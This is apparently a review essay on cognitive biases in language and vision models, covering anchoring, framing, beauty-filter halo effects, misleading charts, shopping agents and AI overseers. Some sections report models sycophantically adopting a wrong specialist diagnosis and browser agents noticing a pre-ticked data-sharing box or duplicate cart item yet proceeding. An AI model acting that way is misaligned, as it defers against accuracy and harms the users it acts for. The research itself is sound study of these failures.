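Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models on 30 biases. They wrote 200 management scenarios with GPT-4o's help and made five tests from each scenario for each bias, 30,000 in all. Anchoring scores averaged 0.39 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.67. Most of the other biases also had positive averages, but two had strongly negative ones. People tend to prefer the current state of affairs (status quo bias) and to sell investments that have gained while keeping those that have lost (the disposition effect). In the tests of these two biases, the models preferred change.

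For comparison, Malberg and colleagues simulated a model that answers at random. It scored about zero on each bias because its shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. The average size of its shifts, ignoring direction, was 0.54, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the real models. The researchers use this undirected measure to compare models' overall bias, but inconsistent answers can raise it even without any bias.

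The same problem affects *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026), which tested eight older models on nine of the biases. Adding a neutral message from the user before the question raised the average size of the shifts by 0.019 to 0.086 in seven models and lowered it by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The seven models may have become more biased or just less consistent. In either case, a score from an isolated question may not hold in a conversation.

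For a larger test, *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases. They made 25 variants of each scenario and wrote every variant at five levels of detail. They collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models and counted how many matched the biased option. The average share of biased answers across the eight biases ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The percentages below are calculated from their scores.

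| Bias | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 27.9% | 21.3% | 43.7% |
| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | 1.8% | 11.4% | 35.5% |
| Confirmation (favouring an existing belief) | 2.8% | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Framing (reacting to how a fact is worded) | 5.9% | 25.5% | 70.4% |
| Interpretation (reading meaning into an unclear event) | 22.1% | 21.8% | 78.9% |
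| Overattribution (blaming character, not circumstances) | 34.4% | 46.0% | 54.1% |
| Prospect theory (avoiding losses too strongly) | 19.4% | 26.3% | 59.0% |
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) | 28.1% | 45.4% | 57.2% |

These scenarios have no control version, so the percentages include guesses. In one example, people start laughing as you enter a room, and the model must label this as good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model guessing at random would be scored as biased two-thirds of the time.

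The answer key is also open to dispute. Another example describes an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress pants and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to pick the second person as the therapist, because they consider either person equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence about jobs, and that answer would usually be right, so a model can lose marks for accurate expectations about what people wear to work. A third example counts it as biased to take 100 coins for certain over a gamble worth 150 on average, though many sensible people would make that choice.

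More detailed prompts cut biased answers on the availability scenarios from 27.8% to as little as 12.9%, but raised them on the overattribution scenarios from 33.3% to as much as 47.7%. Larger models usually did better, though the gains diminished above 32 billion parameters.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Psychologists often blame human biases on fast, intuitive thinking, which slower thinking can correct. If models work similarly, those that reason for longer before answering should be less biased. Kraishan tested this with 30 of the Malberg items, five for each of six biases, on seven models from four families, comparing answers with and without reasoning in each family. The shifts were on average 0.031 larger with reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts within individual models either.

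However, the models did not reason for long. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model ignored the limits and used about 1,000 to 1,600. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a little reasoning doesn't remove these biases, but weak evidence about whether much longer reasoning would.

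In Kraishan's tests, anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered the score on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average. Framing was reversed in every model, averaging −0.336, whereas Malberg and colleagues found an average of 0.41 with their own scoring. Kraishan tested newer models, sampled each answer ten times and used only five framing items, and cannot tell which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

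Other researchers have found that reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models factual and subjective questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. They first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, the anchor, and then asked for the answer. Their index, taken from human research, divides the gap between the median answers after a high and a low anchor by the gap between the anchors. If anchors of 500 and 2,500 produced median answers of 900 and 1,700, the index would be 800/2,000 = 0.4. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest index, 0.278, followed by a reasoning version of Qwen3 at 0.321 and GPT-4o at 0.340. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest, 0.618. Human experiments usually give 0.4 to 0.6.

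This comparison involves different models, so DeepSeek-R1 may have been harder to anchor because it had more factual knowledge, not because of reasoning. Kraishan's paired comparisons test the effect of reasoning better, though they include only five anchoring items.

How strongly a model anchors depends on what it already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, showed no anchoring on real facts and almost complete anchoring on quantities about invented commodities. The precision-weighted average would predict this. A remembered fact is precise, so the anchor gets little weight, but for an invented commodity the anchor is the only information available. Bose points out that relying on it may be rational. The budget question is closer to the second case, because it has no correct figure for the model to know.

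### Asking for five estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing twice and averaging. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for either one estimate or five weighted estimates in one reply. The main study used six model settings, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Averaging can't correct an error that all five estimates share. The model also produces each estimate after processing the earlier ones, so the five are not independent.

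The results differed between models. Only one of the 45 statistical tests Jhang planned in advance showed an effect clearly larger than the size Jhang had set as meaningful, and that effect was harmful. When gpt-oss-120B was told that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, requesting five estimates moved its answers 10.7 points further from the correct 100%. The same request moved Sonnet 5.5's answers 4.2 points closer.

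When anchors were described as random numbers, the request lowered the anchoring index of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from about 0.95 to 0.34, but raised that of gpt-oss-120B from 0.04 to 0.20. These anchoring results were not part of the planned tests.

A follow-up experiment separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using those weights instead of a simple average changed the same measures by less than 0.1 points. The request itself evidently changed the models' estimates.

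GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 barely responded to the random anchors, even when giving a single estimate, so they appear much less biased than the people who watched the wheel of fortune. For GPT-6.1 Sol, this may be another effect of knowledge, because it already knew so many of the answers that Jhang excluded its anchoring results from the planned tests.

### Where the biases come from

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict a huge amount of text, and finetuning teaches it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. A bias could come from either stage, or from chance, because training depends on a random seed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment to separate these three sources.

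The researchers chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their training data are public. The finetuned versions also had opposite biases on some tests, so the researchers could see which training stage the direction of a bias followed. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is.

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, finetuned | T5, pretrained | T5, finetuned |
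|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

To measure the effect of chance, Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each pretrained model three times on its usual instruction data, changing only the random seed. They measured 32 biases, 30 of them from the Malberg battery. Some scores were near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Averages over the three seeds were more stable, and they correlated with the original finetuned models' scores at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

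Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the models' instruction data, a method they call cross-tuning. OLMo is usually finetuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a set of single questions and answers from more than a thousand language tasks. They finetuned OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. The biases of OLMo trained on Flan should resemble those of T5 trained on Flan if instruction data cause them, and those of OLMo trained on Tulu-2 if pretraining does.

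To compare whole patterns of bias, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups. One measure, the silhouette score, is 1 for tight, separate groups and about 0 when the groups overlap completely. It was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. When they used separate scores for each scenario, a clustering algorithm with no information about the models' training sorted them by pretraining with two exceptions. Public versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, finetuned by other developers on two shared datasets, showed the same pattern.

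Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Pretraining mattered more than instruction data in this comparison, but the silhouette score of 0.104 means the clusters overlapped heavily. The finetuning was also light. They trained a limited set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Current models get much more training after pretraining, which could change their biases more.

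Finetuning still mattered here. The pretrained models had almost no bias on the three tests in the table, and finetuning raised scores to as high as 0.53. Pretraining seems to influence which biases finetuning will bring out, and Itzhak and colleagues likewise describe the biases as latent.

The experiment does not show that the models absorbed these biases from human writing. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining text, and any of these differences could have caused the grouping. Both models learned mostly from text written by people, yet they showed opposite belief biases on valid arguments. If models simply picked up human biases from human text, both should have had the same bias.

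### From the same bias to the same prior

A model that makes a human-like error in a battery may have learned the same expectations as people, or it may be recalling descriptions of the classic experiments, which are common in training data. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of a model called Jev on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Jev had to say whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. It answered the original problem correctly all 500 times and an edited version wrongly all 500 times. GPT-5 likewise did well on original illusions and badly on altered ones. A battery that used only the original problem would have missed Jev's error.

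A model's recall of a known experiment can also create an effect. In Asch's conformity experiment, people judge the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and about 37% of their answers follow the group. Bose recreated this with scripted companions. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. In some of those replies, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. When invented symbols replaced the lines, naming the experiment produced conformity 39.2% of the time, close to the human rate. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either description.

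A shared prior should also produce errors of about the right size and in the right direction. Many don't meet this standard:

- Bose found no sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a project because of money already spent, although it is well established in people.
- People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both Gemini settings shifted slightly the other way.
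- People often neglect how common a condition is when they interpret a test result. The models in Jhang's main study gave nearly the answers that Bayes' theorem requires when the problem listed the numbers clearly.
- *OptimismBench* (2026) reports conjunction errors on 0–10% of items for five models, with none for Claude Opus 4.6. Jhang cites an experiment in which GPT-5 made such errors in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%.

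Jev's 100% failure rate on the edited problem conflicts with these low rates, but it comes from a single problem and a different model. Choosing between two statements may also be easier to get wrong than estimating two probabilities.

Similar scores also don't establish that two models have the same bias internally. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the activations of a Llama and a Qwen model that separate prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it. The directions in the two models were almost unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.01, where 1 means identical. However, separately trained models have no common coordinates, so their directions would probably look unrelated even if both models worked in the same way. Steering against the directions reduced biased answers by 26–32%, which the researchers take as a sign of shared organisation.

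The largest gap in this evidence is human data on the same questions. Neither Malberg and colleagues nor Knipper and colleagues gave their scenarios to people, so there is no human score to compare with an anchoring score of 0.39. Bose and the fjord study use human figures from earlier experiments with different questions, which makes the comparison weak because anchoring depends heavily on how much someone knows about the question. A fair comparison would give people and models the same items and vary both the anchor and how much relevant information they have. If a random anchor affected a model's answers gradually less as the model had more information, and the effect shrank at the same rate as in people, that would be much better evidence of a shared prior than a positive anchoring score.

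## Judgment errors on images and screens

The text-based tests of cognitive bias put the misleading information in the question. A VLM can also encounter it in a photograph, a chart or a web page, but researchers have tested this far less often. Even tests that involve pictures or screens often present the misleading information in words, such as a sentence in the prompt, a caption on the image or the text of a product page. Only a few tests depend on how something looks, and fewer still compare models with people who judged the same items.

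### A number printed on a photograph

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) comes close to a visual version of the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Shalankin collected 700 street scenes from 14 cities and made six copies of each. Every copy carried the words "Rate this image as", followed by a score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 out of 10. Six small open models then rated the visual appeal of each copy from 0 to 10.

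The main measure, the share of the variation in a model's ratings that the printed number accounts for, ranged from 0.18 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B. When Qwen3-VL-8B had to answer without step-by-step analysis, it returned exactly the printed number for every scene marked 2, 4, 6 or 8. The text's effect was 2.5 times as large as that of severely degrading the image, so reduced image quality alone does not explain it.

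The anchoring index from human research allows a rough comparison with people, although no one asked people to rate these scenes. In MiniCPM-V-4, a printed 0 lowered the average rating by 1.93 points and a printed 8 raised it by 1.04. Dividing this 2.97-point gap by the 8 points between the anchors gives an index of 0.37, just below the 0.4 to 0.6 typical of human experiments. The same calculation gives 0.92 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

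The printed text is also an instruction, so a model that answers 8 may be following it. Nobody told Tversky and Kahneman's subjects to repeat the number on the wheel. Shalankin therefore tested three of the models with three other wordings, each with all six numbers: "Score: 8/10", "Another person rated this 8/10" and a bare "8/10".

Obedience can't fully explain the effect, because "Score: 8/10" contains no instruction and had the strongest effect. The models don't seem to have treated the number as evidence either, since another viewer's rating, the most informative of the four messages, generally had the weakest effect. The models may simply have copied the number. The prompt told them to return a field called "score", so a picture labelled "Score: 8/10" appears to contain the finished answer. Qwen3-VL-4B copied the 8 every time it was given that label.

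The bare number is the closest match to the wheel, and it had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. A number that belongs in the scene and has nothing to do with ratings, such as a house number or a bus route, would be an even closer match. If that number changed the ratings, neither obedience nor copying would explain it well.

### Favourite answers about slant

*Anchored, Not Graded*, which uses "anchoring" in a different sense, uses pictures of two flat surfaces that meet at a fold. Random dots cover the surfaces, and only changes in the dots' size and spacing reveal how steeply the surfaces slant. People judge the slant to be about 56% of its true value, so a 50° slant looks like about 28°. They can tell whether the fold points towards or away from them about 86% of the time, but do no better than chance when the picture fills a very small part of their view.

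Six families of open models mostly answered 0°, 45° or −45°, whatever the picture showed. A model often gave the same value for more than half of its answers. Typical errors exceeded 40°, and the models could not identify which way the fold pointed.

The models kept giving the same few answers, which were not pulled towards any irrelevant number except when one small model, Moondream, copied an example angle from its prompt. People, by contrast, underestimate every slope but still give larger answers for steeper ones. Noisy vision is a poor explanation for the model whose visual tokens encoded the slant, although very noisy vision could also make answers nearly constant. The researchers attribute the errors to the step from image to words, and suggest that the models favour round numbers because they are so common in text.

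Training on labelled examples cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average error from 48.3° to 4.7°. It then gave 171 different answers to 400 test pictures, up from 3, though the answers still clustered at particular values. The paper also describes earlier networks without a language component. One that learned only to reconstruct such pictures showed several of the human biases, while one trained on the true slants did not. As with the denoisers, human-like errors seem to depend on the task a network learns.

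Models show a milder form of the same tendency when they give ratings. In *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4V repeat a study in which people scored charts from 0 to 100. Most of the human scores fell between 45 and 90, but most of GPT-4V's fell between 70 and 85.

### Faces with and without a beauty filter

The halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with unrelated virtues, such as honesty or intelligence. *Beauty and the Bias* (Gulati, D'Incà et al., 2025) tested seven open models for it with photographs of 462 people, each in an original and a beauty-filtered version. The models had to choose between two words to describe each person, such as "confident" and "insecure". A filter gives no information about character, so an unbiased judge should give the same answer for both versions.

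For 33 pairs of good and bad traits, the filter significantly changed the answers in 92.6% of cases on average (the paper's abstract gives 94.8%). In all but four cases, the change favoured the filtered face. In an earlier study, at least 25 people had rated each picture, and they found 96.1% of the faces more attractive with the filter.

These percentages give the share of traits the filter affected, not the size of the effect. With 462 pairs of faces and 12 answers about each picture, even a slight shift can be statistically significant, so the percentages don't show whether the models' halo effect is larger or smaller than people's. The filter also strengthened gender differences in five of the seven models and weakened differences by age or race in some. Gulati and colleagues report that this agrees with their findings in people.

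The halo effect is one of the better candidates for an inherited bias because the relevant difference is in the picture, the models could have erred in either direction, and nothing in the questions pointed to a famous experiment. The models probably learned it from pictures and descriptions made by people. But a filter might also make someone look younger or happier, and the models may have responded to that. The photographs' licences also ruled out testing commercial models through their online interfaces, so the evidence covers only models with 4 to 13 billion parameters.

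### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead people even when all its numbers are correct. For instance, a bar chart whose axis starts at 90 instead of 0 makes a small difference look large. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on fair and misleading charts. Two of its question sets, CALVI and CHARTOM, came from earlier studies of people.

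| | Fair charts | Misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| People, CALVI | 80% | 39% |
| Models, CALVI | 52% | 24% |
| People, CHARTOM | 89% | 49% |
| Models, CHARTOM | 48% | 22% |

People's accuracy fell by about 40 points and the models' by 26 to 28. The models averaged 26.4% over all the misleading charts, about the same as random answers (25.6%), so they could hardly have done worse. Their smaller drop therefore doesn't mean they were harder to fool.

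Although their overall drops were similar, people and models struggled with different charts. On charts that show quantities as areas, people were right 91.5% of the time and models 7.4%. On charts with two vertical axes, people scored 16.1% and models 35.5%. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, gave eight models six chart tests that people had taken and found that every model's pattern of errors differed reliably from the human one. The best of those models was GPT-4V, which is now very old. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) credits the newer model, not better prompts, with fixing many of GPT-4V's mistakes.

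A misleading chart can also seem harmful just because a model reads charts badly in general. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models*, corrected for this with 800 pairs of charts, one fair and one misleading, drawn from the same data. Each question had seven ordered answers. Their deception score is the extra error on the misleading chart:

score = average of (|M − G| − |O − G|)

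G is the correct option, O is the model's answer for the fair chart, and M is its answer for the misleading one. In one pair, the correct answer was option 6, a moderate increase. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose option 6 for the fair chart but option 2, a moderate decrease, for the misleading chart, which had an upside-down axis. Its answer was off by 4 options on the misleading chart and 0 on the fair one, so this pair adds 4 − 0 = 4 to the total being averaged.

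| Model | Upside-down axis | Axis not starting at zero | Stretched or squashed chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.97 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.19 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 2.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.07 |

The upside-down axis misled the models far more than any other change. A rising line almost always means an increase, so the models seem to have applied a sensible expectation to an unusual chart. Stretching or squashing a chart changes how steep a trend looks to people, but it barely affected the models. This suggests that they relied on what charts usually mean and little on visual impressions. The study had no human group, so it can't show how much people's errors on the same charts would differ.

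Weak vision explains only part of these errors, since models do better when they first have to extract the chart's information. Mahbub and colleagues had each model write down the chart's axes and data before answering, which cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall deception score from 0.099 to 0.024. When Tonglet and colleagues had three models turn the chart into a table and a language model answer from the table alone, accuracy on the misleading charts rose by 15.4 to 19.6 points. The models could evidently read many of the numbers they had failed to use, much as models had failed to use the colour of the blue bananas.

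### A wrong diagnosis alongside the scan

In radiology, the misleading information usually comes as text alongside the picture. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 cases involving the mouth, jaws and face, half with an image and half text only. Average accuracy was 58.8%, but it fell to 35.5% when the prompt added that a specialist had found the case consistent with a particular wrong diagnosis. The same suggestion reduced accuracy less when it wasn't attributed to a specialist.

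Gemini 3 had the highest accuracy without a suggestion, but its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 32.5% with the specialist's suggestion, one of the largest drops. DeepSeek V3.2 lost only 15.5 points. The models' average stated confidence fell much less than their accuracy, from 89.6% to 76.7%, and they were no longer more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Whether a case included an image made no significant difference overall, so the effect comes mainly from the language model. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, a report from the Radiological Society of North America, describes similar problems in ten models that answered 400 examination-style questions.

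Deferring to the specialist may not be a bias. Two specialists working separately agreed on the diagnosis in 193 of the 200 cases. A model that is right 59% of the time should normally give great weight to the opinion of someone that reliable. Deference appears so harmful here because the specialist in the prompt was always wrong.

An accurate patient history can also mislead a model. *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model for Bone Tumor* describes four cases of bone tumour in patients who had recently been injured. The models almost always ranked a fracture or another injury first. One patient was a 15-year-old boy whose scan showed a mass about 13 centimetres long. The models identified his fracture but missed the tumour that had led to it. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

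Models may rely on such text because they get little from the image. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a test of GPT-4V on 206 medical images. The model's first diagnosis was correct for 8.3% of the images without clinical information and 29.1% with it. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* also reports that seven models relied on context. By the weighted-average formula, relying on context is the right response to a poor view. None of these studies gave radiologists the same misleading prompts, so the size of the effect in people is unknown.

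### Shopping from the text of a page

Software agents based on language models can now shop for people. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose between two similar products in a simulated online shop. In some trials, one product had an added line such as "This product is a best seller!" The agents received a simplified version of the page's code and no images, so the trials tested language models on a screen task and did not test vision.

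Thirty people made the same kind of choice 50 times each. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points.

| | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
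| o4-mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are often 3 to 10 times as sensitive as people, or more. The exact ratio is unreliable because only the last of the four human effects was statistically significant, and dividing by an effect that might be close to zero can produce almost any ratio. Averaged over the four features, the human effect was about 7 points and the models' effects ranged from about 13 to 31 points, roughly two to four times as large.

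Part of the gap may come from comparing a group of people with a single model. If one person always buys the cheaper product and another always buys the more expensive one, the average effect of price is zero, even though price determines both choices. A model that applies the same rule in every trial will show a large effect.

The agents seem to have followed simple rules. Most chose the higher-rated product when the ratings differed. When the ratings were equal, many chose the cheaper product, and Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product reached 93.2 points. When the prices were equal too, the added line mattered most, with an effect of 62.1 points on GPT-4o. Telling an agent that its user distrusted expert recommendations nearly eliminated the line's effect.

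Some of these effects are not errors, since a shopper with no other information has good reason to prefer a higher rating or a lower price, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real benefit. The most clearly irrelevant feature is the order in which the agent views the products, and the models differed even in the direction of its effect. GPT-4.1 Nano strongly preferred the first product, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35.4 points less likely to choose it.

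### Interfaces designed to manipulate

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied "dark patterns", which are page designs that steer users into choices against their interests. They built 16 websites, each with one such design, and tested six agents. Four were general models with added browser tools: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Claude Computer Use, were products built to operate a computer. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the rest.

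| Design | People who avoided it alone | Four models with browser tools | Operator and Claude Computer Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | All failed | Both avoided it |
| Harmful setting already selected | 33.3% | All failed | Both stopped to ask the user |
| Confusingly worded consent box | 45.5% | Three failed | Both stopped to ask the user |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | All failed | Both stopped to ask the user |
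| False claim of scarcity or popularity | 90.9% | All avoided it | Both avoided it |
| Wording meant to shame the user | 100% | All avoided it | Both avoided it |

People and the four general models had trouble with many of the same designs, but apparently for different reasons. People skimmed the page for anything that "jumps out", or accepted having to register because other websites require it too. The models sometimes noted the problem and carried on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was ticked, but left it that way because the task did not require them to change it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also noted a duplicate item in the cart and bought it anyway. Most people who had the extra item in their cart removed it.

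The evidence about causes comes from people's and agents' own accounts of their choices, which may not give the real reasons. Operator explained its choices only after finishing each task. Still, the duplicate item is hard to explain as an oversight, because the agent had just mentioned it.

The agents' success against false popularity claims may be consistent with the shopping study, where "best seller" labels influenced many models, because Tang and colleagues recorded only one outcome for each agent and design. A label that raises the chance of a choice by 20 points will often make no difference in a single trial. Agents also avoided some manipulations by accident. GPT-4o explained one success by saying that it had picked the first item at a reasonable price, and it didn't mention the manipulative wording.

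When people supervised Operator, they avoided manipulation more often on ten of the designs, equally often on four and less often on two. For the harmful default setting, avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, and some of the increase came from Operator stopping to ask for confirmation. Supervisors often focused on the path the agent chose, and several overlooked manipulative claims about the other products.

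### The same direction, for different reasons

| Test | Where the misleading information was | People on the same items? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed numbers (Shalankin) | Words on the image | No |
| Beauty filter (Gulati and colleagues) | Appearance of the face | Yes, but with rating scales |
| Misleading charts (Tonglet and colleagues) | Design of the chart | Yes, in earlier studies |
| Paired charts (Mahbub and colleagues) | Design of the chart | No |
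| Wrong diagnosis (Geduk and colleagues) | Prompt | No |
| Shopping (Cherep and colleagues) | Page text | Yes |
| Dark patterns (Tang and colleagues) | Text and layout of the page | Yes |

Only the three face and chart studies build the bias into how an image looks, and only two of them have human data on the same images. The slant study also has human data, but it tests perception without adding misleading information.

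When researchers tested both models and people, the models usually erred in the same direction, but the size of the effect varied widely. Tonglet and colleagues found that misleading designs shifted people's and models' ratings of four pairs of charts by similar amounts. The shopping agents, however, reacted several times as strongly as people. The causes of the errors often differed too. For example, people overlooked a pre-selected setting, while an agent noted it but left it unchanged.

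Finding that models and people err in the same direction is weak evidence of a shared cause, because many of these tests allow errors in only one direction. Showing a model a wrong diagnosis can hardly improve its accuracy, and starting a chart's axis above zero can only exaggerate a difference. The beauty filter is a better test because the models could have preferred the unfiltered faces.

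## Models as overseers: what shared errors do

An overseer is a person or model that checks, grades or approves the output of another person or model. A VLM could check the work of an inspector who measures parts in photographs, a designer about to publish a chart, or another VLM that writes captions. An overseer helps only on items that it gets right and the person or model it checks gets wrong, so its value depends on which items it gets wrong as well as how many.

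### The joint miss rate

Suppose a person and a model look for faults in the same photographs, and someone investigates whenever either of them reports one. If the person misses a share a of the faults and the model misses a share b, the share that both miss is:

joint miss rate = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second depends on the error correlation, ρ, which measures how far the two judges' failures on the same items exceed that overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study pairs of language models.

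Suppose a person misses 20% of faults and a model misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time. The standard deviations of their errors are 0.4 and 0.3, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 3.6 percentage points, which raises the joint miss rate to 5.6%. The joint rate can't exceed 10%, because the model misses only 10% of faults. At 10%, the person's check adds nothing, because the person misses every fault the model misses.

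A less accurate model can be the better partner if its errors are less correlated with the person's. If the person misses 20% of the faults, a model that misses 15% independently of the person leaves 3% undetected. A model that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the person's, leaves about 3.6%.

The formula leaves out false alarms, which also add up. If the person and the model each independently wrongly flag 5% of the good parts, someone will have to investigate almost 10% of the good parts.

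### How often people and models fail on the same items

Researchers who compare human and machine vision usually report a related measure called error consistency, written κ. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from a standard measure of agreement between raters:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two judges agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. The statistic κ measures how far their agreement exceeds what independent judges with the same accuracies would reach. It is 0 when they agree no more than independent judges would, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same items.

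For the person and model above, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At a correlation of 0.3, both find 75.6% of the faults and both miss 5.6%. The observed agreement is therefore 0.812, and κ is 0.072/0.26, or about 0.28. If the person misses every fault that the model misses, κ is only 0.62, because the person makes twice as many errors. A low κ can therefore come from a difference in accuracy as well as from different errors.

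*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as a rate of copying. If two judges are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, while answering the rest independently, to produce the observed overlap. The paper also shows that estimates of κ are noisy, with 95% confidence intervals that can span about 0.2 even with 400 trials. Its reanalysis of earlier results still found the general gap between people and machines, but many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

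In the 2020 study, image classifiers agreed with people little more than chance would predict, although they agreed with one another more than people agreed with each other. *LAION-C* (2025) reports higher agreement for newer vision models. Two studies from 2026 include current VLMs. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues) used ordinary questions about images, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi) used black silhouettes of objects.

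| Test | Judges compared | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar kinds of picture (*LAION-C*) | Vision models and people | 0.15–0.45 |
| Questions about images (Kang and colleagues) | One person and the majority of the others | 0.63 |
| Questions about images (Kang and colleagues) | Best VLMs and the majority of people | About 0.4 |
| Silhouettes (Athreya and Malladi) | Two people | 0.49 |
| Silhouettes (Athreya and Malladi) | Best VLMs and a panel of ten people | 0.54–0.59 |

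Kang and colleagues collected answers from 153 people and 20 models. Most trials used 960 questions with two options each, so when a person and a model were both wrong, they had given the same wrong answer. People were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and took as long as they liked. Thirteen models scored above 66.9%, but only six scored above 81.0%. The human miss rate in the formula therefore depends heavily on how carefully the person looks.

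The κ of 0.4 probably understates how much the best models' errors overlap with people's. Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 93.5% of the time. Between a model that accurate and a person who is right 81% of the time, κ can't exceed about 0.46, even if the person makes every error the model makes.

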